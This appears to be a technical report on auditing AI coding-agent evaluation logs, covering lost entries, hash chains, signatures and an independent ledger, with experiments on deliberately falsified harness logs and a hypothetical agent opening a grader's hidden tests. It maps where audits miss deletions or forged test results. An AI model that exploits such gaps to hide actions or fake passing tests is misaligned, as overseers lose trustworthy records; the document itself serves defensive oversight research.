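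If a harness doesn't log its compactions, a sudden fall in the number of tokens sent to the model can reveal them. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.) Transect infers possible compactions this way and labels them separately from those the harness recorded. But a fall in the token count shows only roughly when a compaction took place, not what the model lost. To preserve this information, the harness should log each compaction as an event, with the messages it removed, the summary, and the prompt that produced the summary. Pilditch and colleagues recover this prompt from Inspect logs where they can.

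### Sub-agents, parallel branches and retries

The main agent in the paper-writing run made 554 tool calls. It delegated tasks 79 times to sub-agents, other agents that it started to search the literature, write sections or review drafts. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, and Pilditch and colleagues attribute 89% of them to sub-agents. Someone who read all of the main agent's output would still have missed about 11.5 million tokens.

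If a harness saves no log for a sub-agent, the main log may still contain the instruction that started it. The instruction shows what the main agent asked for, but the sub-agent may have done something else. By default, Transect classifies sub-agents by their instructions, and the researchers warn that a sub-agent asked to survey literature could spend its run debugging and still be labeled as literature work.

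In this run the harness kept logs of the sub-agents, but it was still hard to follow work from one to another. Across 131 sessions (separately logged conversations or tasks), the researchers found 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written. They could not establish the purpose of 558 of these (61%), partly because their own tool did not yet interpret all the shell commands and direct messages. To address the remaining difficulty, they suggest that harnesses record what each read returned, which version of the file it was, and what each sub-agent sent back when it finished.

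Separate logs can also lose the order of events. Transect numbers all the agents' replies on one scale, but it may place a sub-agent's activity after the event that started it, whatever the real timing was. Pilditch and colleagues therefore caution that these positions do not show which of two agents acted first, or whether they worked at the same time. To find out whether one agent had read another's warning before acting, a reviewer would need accurate timestamps or a log of the message arriving.

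Software engineers handle a similar problem by giving each operation an identifier and recording the identifier of the operation that started it. In OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, each timed operation is called a span, and the span that started it is its parent. A reviewer can detect a missing parent entry because its children's entries still contain its identifier, but a missing child entry may go unnoticed because other entries may not refer to it. To make missing child entries detectable, a harness can record the start of each sub-agent in the parent's log and, at the end, how many sub-agents the parent started.

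Developers of ordinary software often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. They may choose which traces to keep when an operation begins, before anybody knows whether it will be important. Sampling is reasonable for measuring how fast a website responds, but it can't support a claim about every action in 500 runs, so evaluators who rely on traces need to turn sampling off.

Retries can also split the history of a run. When Inspect retries a failed run within an evaluation, it stores the earlier errors in the "error_retries" field. An error message may not show what the agent did before the failure, so the reviewer may also need the log of the failed attempt. If the developer retries the whole evaluation, Inspect creates a new log file and leaves the old one in place. A developer who hands over only the newest file leaves out part of the history, perhaps without realising it.

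If the developer has turned on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run's state, a run retried after a crash continues from the latest checkpoint. Otherwise it starts again from the beginning. The log needs to identify the checkpoint because the agent may have kept working after saving it. That work could have affected systems outside the sandbox, and restoring the checkpoint would not undo those effects.

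Inspect warns that retries can change the results too. If certain tasks trigger a bug in the agent, they get more attempts than the others and so a better chance of success. To check for this, a reviewer needs to know which runs the developer retried.

### Event queues that overflow

An evaluator may also record operating system events, such as new processes and network connections, to cover what the harness's log leaves out. The operating system usually puts these events in a queue of limited size, where another program reads them. If an agent's test suite starts thousands of processes in a few seconds, events can arrive faster than the program can read them. Once the queue is full, the system has to delay the processes or discard events.

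When its queue is full, Linux's audit system can make processes wait for a time. If there is still no room, it discards the new event and, depending on its settings, continues silently, prints a warning or halts the machine. It also keeps a drop counter, a running total of the events it has lost.

Many newer monitoring tools use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. With the older type of eBPF buffer, the program reading the events receives a count of those it missed. With the newer ring buffer, the small program only gets an error when there is no room, so its developer has to add code that counts these failures. Without that code, lost events leave no sign. OpenTelemetry's standard component for sending spans in batches also has a limit, which is 2,048 spans by default, and it drops new ones when it is full.

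To use a drop counter, the evaluator saves its value just before and after each run. If the value rises from 120 to 123, the system lost three events during that time. The counter doesn't show what those events were, and if several sandboxes share a machine, it may not show which run they came from. If the three were connection events, the evaluator couldn't decide the internet claim from that log alone. An unchanged counter is evidence that this queue lost nothing, but the program that reads the queue could still fail afterwards.

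Unusual content can stop a recorder even when the load is light. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, one agent's log contained 4.5 million escaped null characters (invisible characters with the code zero), which crashed both programs writing the outside log. The researchers changed the programs to handle such characters and rebuilt that run's entries from the file on disk.

### Losses in export and storage

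A complete log can still lose data when someone converts it into a more convenient form. For example, Inspect can produce short summaries of runs, which load much faster than the full log. The summaries leave out images, cut long metadata to about 1,000 characters and keep only the value of each score. A developer who exports these summaries to a spreadsheet and deletes the full logs loses almost everything a reviewer would need to check the scores.

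Inspect stores repeated text only once and puts references to it in the main log. A program that reads the log has to replace those references with the text. If an export script skips this step, the exported file can have the right number of events but lack the content of some of them.

Pilditch and colleagues point out that a missing token count is different from a recorded zero. Some of Transect's totals still treat missing parts as zero, so the paper advises users to check how each total is defined before relying on it. An event that the harness logged can also be missing from Transect's tables because the part of the tool that extracts it did not run.

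Some tools make gaps harder to overlook. The Inspect function that reads runs one by one stops with an error if the evaluation did not finish successfully, unless the user has turned this check off. Even so, the safest approach is to keep the original files and count the runs, messages and tool calls before and after every conversion. The counts may differ because some conversions remove duplicates on purpose. For example, exports from OpenClaw, the agent software that the paper-writing agent used, repeat earlier entries, and Transect removes the repeats on import. Whoever converts the logs should therefore record how many entries the conversion removed and why, so that a reviewer can tell removed duplicates from lost events.

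## Checks that use only the harness's own record

If the developer of the 500 repair tasks hands over only the 470 usable logs, a reviewer can test their structure with a program, verify any hashes or signatures that protect them, and read them. These checks only compare the harness's record with itself. They can expose damage and contradictions, but a log can pass every check if the harness consistently left something out.

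### Checking the structure

A program can check a log's structure without interpreting what the agent did, so a reviewer can easily check all 470 logs this way. It makes sense to follow this order, because the later steps use fields that the earlier ones confirm:

1. Check that the file opens, matches the schema of its format and has every required field.
2. Find the event that starts the run and the status that ends it.
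3. Check that the sequence numbers have no gaps or repeats.
4. Match every tool call to exactly one result, and every result to a call.
5. Follow every reference to a sub-agent and confirm that it leads to a log.
6. Check that each request to the model contains the previous reply and the tool output that followed it, unless the log records a compaction in between.

Some log formats come with a validator for the first step of checking. Harbor's validator for its ATIF format lists all the errors in a file at once. In the documentation's example, the log's first step is numbered 0 instead of 1, and the agent's name is missing. Inspect can print the schema of its logs, which a reviewer can use to build a similar check.

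The version of the software used to open the log also matters. Inspect used to read some truncated logs as empty, but a fix now makes it raise an error. A reviewer using an older version could mistake a damaged log for a run in which nothing happened.

A valid log can still lack fields needed to check the claim. For example, NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Subagent Trajectory Ref*, which documents how NVIDIA's software refers to a sub-agent's log, lists two identifiers for that log, both optional. The reviewer should therefore add the fields from the claim's worksheet to the list of required fields.

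A reviewer can check whether an Inspect log continues to the end of a run by looking at its events, which are listed in the UK AI Security Institute's reference page *inspect_ai.event*. One event marks the start of each run. Others record scores, errors and limits, and a limit event shows which limit stopped the run, such as time or tokens. If a log has a start event but no score, error or limit event, the harness probably stopped writing before the run was over.

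Sequence numbers reveal a lost entry only if the harness assigned them before the loss. A conversion program that numbers the steps afterwards will count up from 1 without a gap, even if the harness had already lost events. For converted logs, such as Harbor's logs of OpenHands runs, the reviewer should ask for the original event files.

Reviewers should check that every tool result refers to a recorded call and that every call has a result. Harbor's validator checks the references in tool results, so it should catch a result that refers to a nonexistent call. A call with no result may be the last record of a command that crashed the harness. Inspect stores a call and its result in a single event, so reviewers of Inspect logs should compare the calls in each model reply with the tool events that follow, and look for tool events with no completion time.

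Inspect also keeps a trace log, described in UK AISI's *Tracing*, with separate entries for the start and end of an action, such as a tool call or a model request. If a result is missing from the main log, the trace log may show whether the command finished.

A reference to a sub-agent should lead to exactly one log. The ATIF Python package on PyPI checks that no two embedded sub-agent logs have the same identifier. The converter for Docent, a log-analysis tool from Transluce, can't follow these references. It stops with an error when a log contains one or continues in another file. A failed import therefore doesn't prove that data is missing, but stopping with an error is safer than silently skipping the reference.

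The sixth check works because the harness normally has to resend the earlier conversation with every request. A compaction is a legitimate exception, and a sample log in a code repository hosted by Google shows how a harness can document one. The log refers to three other logs, for generating a summary, asking questions and providing answers, and gives the name of the file where the run continues. Another sample in the same repository marks the steps carried over from the earlier conversation as copied, so a reviewer can avoid counting them twice.

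The reviewer can also add up any token counts and compare the sum with the logged total. In Harbor's example of a short run, two model replies used 520 and 600 input tokens, and the logged total is 1,120. If the harness kept the total separately, a match is good evidence that no entries are missing. But a total calculated from the saved entries will match even when others are missing.

### A log with two gaps

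The table shows an invented log of the SymPy repair. For each model reply, the last column lists the entries that, according to the log, the harness sent to the model beforehand.

| No. | Event | Content | Entries sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Instructions and list of tools | |
| 2 | Model reply | call_1: search for the relevant file | 1 |
| 3 | Tool result | call_1: one matching file | |
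| 4 | Model reply | call_2: edit the file | 1–3 |
| 5 | Tool result | call_2: file changed | |
| 6 | Model reply | call_3: run the tests | 1–5 |
| 8 | Model reply | call_4: submit the patch | 1–7 |
| 9 | Tool result | call_4: patch received | |
| 10 | End | Status: success | |

Three of the checks show that entry 7 is missing. The entry numbers jump from 6 to 8, call_3 has no result, and the request for entry 8 included an entry that the log doesn't contain. The reviewer can infer that the model received a result for the test command before it submitted the patch, but not whether the tests passed.

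The other gap is between entries 5 and 6. Suppose the model first replied with two tool calls at once, one of which would have opened the grader's hidden tests. Suppose also that the harness, like SWE-agent in the runs described earlier, rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

None of the six checks detects this gap. The two messages never received numbers, so the sequence has no break. The refused calls aren't in the log, so they don't show up as calls without results. The harness fills in the last column from its saved entries, so the request for entry 6 seems to contain everything it should.

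A reviewer might still detect the missing messages if the log includes the model provider's count of input tokens. The actual request for entry 6 contained two more messages than the log lists, so the count would be higher than the text of entries 1 to 5 would produce. If the extra messages are short, the difference could be too small to notice. It would be better for the harness to save each request exactly as sent, because the reviewer could then read the extra messages.

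These checks are most useful for finding accidental losses, because a crash or failed export often leaves inconsistencies like those around entry 7. They are much less effective at finding losses that happen before the harness creates an entry.

### Hash chains and signatures

Someone could edit a log after the run without changing its structure. A harness can make such edits detectable by sealing its log, Dai and colleagues' term for protecting it with a hash or signature that the harness computes itself.

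In a hash chain, each entry gets a hash that depends on both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. To verify the chain, a reviewer recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones. If somebody changed entry 5 but not the stored hashes, the reviewer's value for h_5 would not match the stored one. If they also changed the stored h_5, the mismatch would move to h_6, which depends on h_5.

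But calculating the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash after the edit. Digital signatures make this harder because the harness signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An outsider who edits the log can't produce new signatures, but a developer who controls the harness has the key and can sign a rewritten log.

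Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on a four-level scale:

| Level | Protection | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries undetected |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify the log without relying on the original system |

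A higher level on this scale does not necessarily include the protections of the levels below it. For example, a signed hash chain doesn't prevent someone from deleting the latest entries.

In the formula, each hash depends only on its own entry and the ones before it. If somebody deletes entries 7 to 10 from a log of ten, the first six hashes and their signatures therefore remain valid, and so does the shorter log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports this weakness in its own signed, hash-chained log. Verification caught edits but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

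The structural check for a final status would catch a simple deletion, since the "success" entry would be gone too. But anyone with the signing key could write a new final entry after entry 6 and sign it.

The remedy is to store a checkpoint, consisting of the number of entries and the last hash, with a party the developer doesn't control, such as the reviewer or a public timestamping service. The harness sends the checkpoint when a run ends. If it records ten entries and the developer later hands over six, the reviewer knows that four are missing. If the developer hands over a rewritten chain of ten entries, its last hash won't match the checkpoint.

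A checkpoint protects only the entries written before it. If the harness made its last checkpoint after entry 6 and then crashed at entry 10, someone could remove entries 7 through 10 without detection. Long runs therefore need checkpoints at intervals as well as one at the end.

If the developer sends the hashes only when handing over the logs, the hashes can't reveal changes made before that day. In Zhao's email example, the agent's log was signed and hash-chained, but nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint, so verification could not rule out that the firm had rewritten the whole chain.

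*Mandato* (2026), a proposal for logging and controlling agents' actions, includes a plan to measure how long an independent verifier needs to check a million-entry log against outside checkpoints. In a separate test of completeness, researchers would restart parts of the system during operation and count how many calls still have a log entry. The target is 100%, and any missing entry counts as a defect. This test relies on more than the chain because it compares the log with the calls that the receiving systems observed.

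### Sealing a false log

Hashes and signatures protect whatever the harness wrote, even if it was false. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider's log, then changing aider's code so that it wrote a false log while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that every test had passed after the change.

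The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, while a ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods. The researchers built both the chain and the falsifications, so the test can't show how often real harnesses write false logs. The chain was also bound to verify, because aider calculated the hashes from text that was already false. Still, the result shows that a valid signature doesn't prove a log is complete.

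Zhao proves a more general version. A claim may be true of one run but false of a second that differs only in one forbidden action, which the harness leaves out of the log. The two logs contain the same entries, so their hashes and signatures match. A checkpoint of those entries would also match, even if an independent party held it. Any method that relied on this evidence would have to give both runs the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong for the second run.

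The proof applies when no independent record would show the forbidden action. Seals are still useful because they address a different risk. With a seal and an early checkpoint, the developer of the 500 tasks could show that nobody had edited the 470 logs after seeing the scores. That protects the reviewer, and also protects an honest developer from a false accusation.

### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

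Few developers could currently provide such evidence. Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, SWE-agent, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that none kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Three of the sixteen harnesses (cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness) kept an append-only audit log, but only the harness itself wrote to it. Only deepseek-harness stored a checksum of its log. The other thirteen harnesses kept no such log.

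The researchers also rated the ordinary session logs and found that fourteen of the sixteen frameworks either kept no lasting log or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. For those frameworks, a difference between two copies of a log isn't evidence of tampering.

In this audit, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 judged each framework three times and had to cite a file and line number for every verdict. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then repeated the audit and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. It differed only on aider, giving partial credit where Claude had given none. Neither model found a framework that met the standard.

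Two human annotators judged a sample of verdicts on other properties, such as whether a framework had automated tests, and agreed with Claude on 26 of 33. This was just below the 80% threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they made no claims about those properties. The sample didn't include the verdicts on outside checking, so those verdicts depend on the two models and the code they quoted. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, which excluded Claude Code, and the sixteen it covered didn't include Inspect.

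### The cost of sealing

A seal adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts every tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. In 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. They give 1 to 30 seconds as the typical time for a model reply. At the median delay, Aegis would have added less than five seconds in total to the main agent's 554 tool calls in the paper-writing run described earlier.

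Sealing probably accounts for only a small part of the 8.3 milliseconds, because this figure also includes a network round trip and the policy check. Researchers who measured the separate steps found much shorter times:

- *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a median of 0.023 milliseconds to sign a short message and 0.067 to verify the signature.
- *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which used a different type of signature, reports about 0.1 milliseconds to sign and less than 0.015 to extend the hash chain.
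- In *Proof of Execution* (2026), sealing took 0.8 milliseconds of the roughly 2.7 that the whole system added to each execution.

These tests used research systems, and a busy production system could be slower. But the slowest of the three would have to be about a thousand times slower to take as long as a one-second model reply.

A system with low delays can still lose log entries. The system in *Authenticated Workflows* writes its audit log in the background from a memory buffer, so a crash could erase the newest entries, and a seal can't recover them.

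### What readers learn from a log

A careful reader might notice problems that a program can't, such as an agent that reports test results without having run any tests. In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues measured how well models and people notice such problems.

Five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) each ran fourteen coding tasks twice, for 140 runs in total. Eight of the tasks use small repositories that recreate faults from real production incidents, and the other six come from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5, and each run had a seven-minute limit.

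Claude Sonnet 5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then served as examiners. For each run, an examiner received the harness's log, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code changes. It had to list the agent's steps, identify the fault in the code, decide whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether somebody had altered the log. It also had to quote the passages that supported each answer. Groups of volunteers did parts of the same work.

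| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault, with the log | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 tasks |
| Named the fault, from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% | Not tested |
| Called an altered log altered | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
| Called an unaltered log altered | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |
| Evidence corroborated, in the examiner's view | 87% | 96% | 94% | Not tested |
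| Evidence corroborated, by a fixed rule | 69% | 41% | 48% | Not tested |

### Finding the fault

The first two rows show that logs help identify what was wrong with the code. Part of that result came from the test output and code changes supplied with each log. With only those two items, Claude named the fault in 64% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%. Adding the log raised these figures to 91% and 81%.

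Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.2 graded the answers against a key, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. DeepSeek V4 Pro helped grade its own answers. People who graded a sample of the answers were somewhat stricter, so the true rates may be a little lower. Claude may also have had an advantage in reading logs of its own runs, but it did nearly as well on logs from agents that ran on other companies' models, naming the fault in 83% of runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro and 88% of runs by GPT-5.5.

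The examiners were less thorough in listing the agent's actions. In the median case, each examiner's list covered only 33% to 40% of the relevant actions, though it rarely included one that hadn't happened. A reviewer can use such a list as a summary of the agent's actions, but not as a complete record of them.

### Noticing an altered log

For the test of altered logs, the researchers copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, to turn a failed test into a passed one), or added one for an event that never happened.

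The researchers first made sure that the changes weren't too obvious. When Claude could compare both versions of a log side by side, it initially picked the altered one 84% of the time. The script that made the changes had left giveaways, such as copied entries without new identifiers and deleted messages whose tokens were still counted. Structural checks might have caught some of these. After five rounds of repairs, Claude picked the altered version 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

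The examiners then saw one version at a time, as a real reviewer would. Claude flagged about half of the altered logs and few of the unaltered ones. Gemini flagged far more of the altered logs, but only because it flagged many more logs in general. Both models flagged altered logs at a rate about 43 percentage points higher than unaltered ones. DeepSeek and the human annotators were worse at telling the versions apart, with differences of 29 and 27 points.

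These rates would cause problems in a real review, where most logs are probably unaltered. Suppose somebody had altered 10 of the 470 logs, and the examiners performed as they did in the experiment. Claude would flag about 5 of the altered logs and 24 of the other 460. Gemini would flag about 9 of the altered logs and 192 of the others. A reviewer could check Claude's 29 flagged logs by hand, but would still miss about half of the altered ones.

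Harmless features of a log can also look suspicious. To save space, the researchers had replaced repeated text in some logs with placeholders. The SWE-agent logs contained many of these placeholders, and Gemini wrongly flagged 18 of the 20 unaltered SWE-agent logs as altered. The researchers estimate that placeholders raised Gemini's false-alarm rate across all the logs by about ten percentage points.

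Every group of readers was better at noticing invented entries than removed ones. Claude caught 66% of the invented entries and 39% of the removed ones, while people caught 46% and 35% respectively. Unlike an invented entry, a removal may leave nothing in the text for a reader to doubt.

This was even clearer with the 28 logs that aider had falsified during the run. Claude and DeepSeek read them along with 14 honest logs and judged whether each was a faithful account. Neither model could tell the logs with a missing reply from the honest ones. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 falsified logs with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest logs for which it gave a usable answer. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the logs with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones.

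Claude expressed doubt about all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, which described a test run that had no output in the log. But when the researchers asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the same paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A reviewer who uses a model to summarise logs should therefore also ask it directly whether anything in them lacks support.

### Judging the evidence

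The last two rows of the table concern the passages the examiners quoted. Dai and colleagues counted a passage as corroborated if it came from something other than the agent's own words. In one log, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote "All checks pass". Only the tool output counted as corroborated.

All three examiners overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated, Claude by 18 points, Gemini by 55 and DeepSeek by 46. The rule that determined the true share was sometimes wrong, but human annotators agreed with it on 82 of 100 sampled passages. Before repeating the experiment on runs driven by GPT-5.5, the researchers predicted that Claude would overestimate by at least 10 points, and it overestimated by 30.

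The rule was also lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotes came from material that the harness had not written. This figure was bound to be low, since test output and code changes were the only such material the examiners had. Between 4% and 15% of the quotes did not appear anywhere in the material.

A program can correct for both problems by searching the log for each quoted passage, rejecting the quotes it doesn't find, and labeling the rest as agent text or tool output. The reviewer then doesn't have to rely on the examiner to judge its own evidence.

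### Using these checks on the 470 logs

The reviewer of the 500 repair tasks should start with the structural checks and ask the developer to explain each failure. How much a missing entry matters depends on the claim. The lost test output in the invented log would not affect the score, because the grader ran the tests again, but it would matter for a claim that the agent never submitted a patch it knew to be faulty. If the developer can't recover the output, the reviewer can't determine whether that claim is true for this run.

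The reviewer can confirm that the files are the ones the harness wrote if the logs have seals and somebody else received the final hashes as the runs ended. The reviewer and developer have to arrange this before the first run.

Reading the logs is most useful for finding things they do contain. A model can search the 300 passing runs for signs that the agent copied the fix from the repository's version history, and a person can then check the passages it quotes.

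Reading the harness's record more carefully can't confirm that no run reached the internet, because the harness may not have recorded every connection. Giving the examiners a ledger as well isn't enough either. When Dai and colleagues did this for the 140 runs, the share of faults that each examiner named changed by about two percentage points or less. They did not ask the examiners to use the ledger to look for alterations, and instead used a program to compare the two records.

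## Comparing the record with one kept outside the harness

The harness's log can be the same whether an agent broke no rule or the harness left a violation out. Reviewers can distinguish these cases by comparing the log with a second record kept outside the harness.

Zhao bases this argument on a lemma. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves behind. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If a sound rule receives the same records in two worlds, but the claim is true in only one, it must return "undecidable" in both, since either other verdict would be wrong in one of them.

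The results that follow from the lemma rest on these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party can't change or forge these records.

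### What a self-written log can settle

For any world in which every action complied with the policy, there is another world with the same log and one unlogged violation. By the lemma, a sound rule that reads only this log can never return "supported", even if the log is sealed.

The same argument applies to approvals. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action, and only the agent's own interface logs the approvals. The log could then look the same even if nobody had approved anything. An independent approval log solves this only if it includes the details that the policy depends on. If a server logs that somebody approved an email but omits the recipient, the reviewer can't tell whether that person approved sending it to the actual recipient.

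Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. One authentic entry in a gateway's log showing a forbidden connection disproves a claim that there were none, because any account consistent with the records must include that connection.

The assumption that the audited party never logs an action it did not take is doubtful for software. A harness can write an entry twice by mistake, and Dai and colleagues made aider log a report of tests that the model had never written. Without the assumption, even more histories fit the same entries, so the self-written log is still insufficient on its own. Contradictions that rest only on the harness's log also become weaker evidence, so a reviewer who finds an incriminating entry there should look for confirmation elsewhere.

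A second record doesn't guarantee support either. Zhao points out that these results give only necessary conditions, and that support would also require, for example, a gateway that no action can bypass. The gateway must also record accurately, and a recorder outside the harness can lose data too, for example in the event queues described earlier.

### How the ledger works

Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind for coding agents. Every harness has to call the model and act on the sandbox, so they placed recorders at these two points:

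1. A proxy, through which all model traffic passes, logs every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
2. An observer logs every process that starts in the sandbox and every file that changes. In some later runs it also logged each process's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed.
3. A small program copies the harness's log while the harness is writing it, so a later edit to the log file shows up as a difference between the copies.
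4. A database stores all of this in a table that accepts new rows but no changes. Each row is chained to the one before by a hash, and a public timestamping service dates the latest row.
5. After the run, a program splits the harness's log into units and compares them with the ledger.

A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. The five harnesses in the study store units in five formats, from a chat log to a database, so each format needs its own rule for splitting the log into units. Each rule takes 15 to 26 lines of code, and the rest of the mechanism takes about 230.

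The comparison, or reconciliation, runs in both directions. The program checks the ledger against the log to find omissions, which are units that passed between the harness and the model but are missing from the log. It also checks the log against the ledger, in what is called the reverse check, to find fabrications and rewrites, which are units in the log that never passed between the two. Rewrites are reported because a reworded unit no longer matches the original in the ledger. A unit has to match text within a single ledger row, so an invented sentence pieced together from fragments of several rows doesn't count as a match.

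The comparison has to run in both directions. Checking that every ledger entry appears in the log reveals a reply the harness dropped, but not a false test report it added to an otherwise accurate log. Finding the false report requires checking that every log entry appears in the ledger, which would miss the dropped reply.

The structural checks detected only one of the two gaps in the invented SymPy log from the previous section. A ledger would reveal both. The proxy would have logged the model's reply, with its two tool calls, before the harness rejected it, so the program would report both calls as missing. The test output missing from the harness's log would also be in the ledger, because the harness sent it to the model with the next request. The reviewer could then see whether the tests had passed when the agent submitted its patch.

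The program does not match the ledger's process and file entries against anything, because the harness's log has no corresponding entries. For example, when a test script starts another program, the harness logs only the original command. To find out what the script did, a reviewer has to search the process entries directly or write a separate check for them.

### Text that the ledger should not contain

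Harnesses also log some text that they never send to the model. When an agent submits its work, mini-SWE-agent logs a note that the last action was not executed. The output of a run's final tool call is also usually logged but not sent, because no further request to the model follows it. The reverse check would report such text as fabricated in most logs of some harnesses, so the researchers wrote seven exemptions for it.

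The exemptions depend on where a unit is in the log or how it relates to the ledger. For example, when the model's edit is malformed, aider prints a diagnostic message and logs it as if the model had written it. The program exempts the message if the same text appears in a later request that the proxy logged, which shows that it came from the harness. The researchers first drafted an exemption based on the diagnostic's wording, but replaced it because a dishonest harness could have put the same wording in a false entry.

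An exemption reduces false alarms by making the program ignore something, so the program also won't report a real alteration in the same place. Reviewers should therefore read the list of exemptions before relying on a result of "no differences found".

### Tests on logs the program had not seen

A reviewer receives one log at a time and has no clean copy to compare it with. Dai and colleagues tested the program under the same conditions, using copies of logs in which they had removed, rewritten or added one unit.

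The first of these tests used runs driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers wrote the rules for splitting logs without using the logs from these runs, but they added some exemptions after reading them. For the next test, they drove three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 and committed every rule and exemption to a public repository before the first run. They later repeated this test with cline and opencode, using the same rules.

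| | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | GPT-5.5, three harnesses | GPT-5.5, cline and opencode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed units found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 | 21 of 21 |
| Rewritten units found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 | 10 of 12 |
| Added units found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 | 21 of 23 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 | 52 of 56 |
| Unaltered logs flagged by the reverse check, with exemptions named beforehand | 37 of 115 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 56 |
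| Unaltered logs flagged by the reverse check, with all exemptions | 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 56 |

The number of false alarms in the DeepSeek column depended heavily on the exemptions. With only the three exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 unaltered logs, or 32%. SWE-agent wrote 27 of those logs, which were flagged because of its final tool output. The researchers had already exempted final outputs for cline but not yet for SWE-agent. With all seven exemptions, the check flagged one log, but that figure makes the check look better than it is because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the false alarms.

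The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because nobody could adjust the rules afterwards. The reverse check flagged none of the 140 unaltered logs in the two tests combined, but the sample is small enough that the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a reviewer of the 470 repair logs would have to investigate nine or ten unaltered ones, which is manageable.

A program that never reports anything would also have no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a run on a different task. The program flagged all 199.

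The program also reported missing units in some unaltered logs, including 15 of the 84 from the three-harness test. The researchers don't count these as false alarms because SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls. The comparison shows that something is missing but not why, so a reviewer would still have to find out whether a bug or a person removed it.

Five of the 52 alterations found for cline and opencode were counted only after the researchers corrected the scoring. The original script could not read opencode's exported database properly and found only three of the eight removals in opencode's logs. The researchers decoded the export and found all eight, but recorded their prediction as missed.

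Some of the missed alterations were important. In a mini-SWE-agent log, the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final tool output, and the reverse check did not flag it because final outputs are exempt. It also missed the same change in a cline log, where the exemption for shortened tool outputs applied. For a claim about whether tests passed, the reviewer should therefore check exempt outputs separately.

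An adversarial test exposed one weakness in the comparison, and after a small repair the program caught every attempt in a second round.

### A false result that also reaches the model

A ledger of model traffic contains whatever the harness sent, including any false statements. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying the code around mini-SWE-agent. When a task's test failed, the modified code replaced the output with a passing result before it reached the model or the log. The harness's log and the proxy's log then showed the same false result.

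The false result appeared in 11 of 14 runs. In the other three, the test never produced a failure for the code to replace. Comparing exit codes caught all 11, because the observer had logged that the test process failed while the harness's log showed a pass. The same check flagged none of 14 unmodified runs.

The agent repaired the fault in 12 of the 14 runs anyway. In the other two, Claude correctly reported that the fault was still there when it had only the harness's log, but wrongly reported it as fixed when it also had the ledger. A reviewer can mistake independent confirmation that a message was sent for confirmation that the message is true, and needs the process entries to tell the difference.

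For the 500 repair tasks, the developer could make the same check on the tests that agents ran while working. The exit code would show whether a test command failed, but not which tests failed or what they printed.

### Who controls the ledger

The harness must not be able to write to the ledger or bypass the proxy to reach the model. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness and the observer used separate database accounts, and each run's network had a single exit, which led to the proxy. No connection outside this route succeeded in any of the 84 runs in the three-harness test.

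Such confinement can change how the agent performs. When the researchers repeated the aider runs with falsified logs on a confined network, aider could no longer download a list of model settings. It fell back to a limit of 4,096 output tokens, down from 128,000 in the original runs, and seven runs ended after one model call. The researchers then set the limit by hand and reran the test. A developer who adds a ledger to an evaluation should compare a few runs with and without it before reporting scores.

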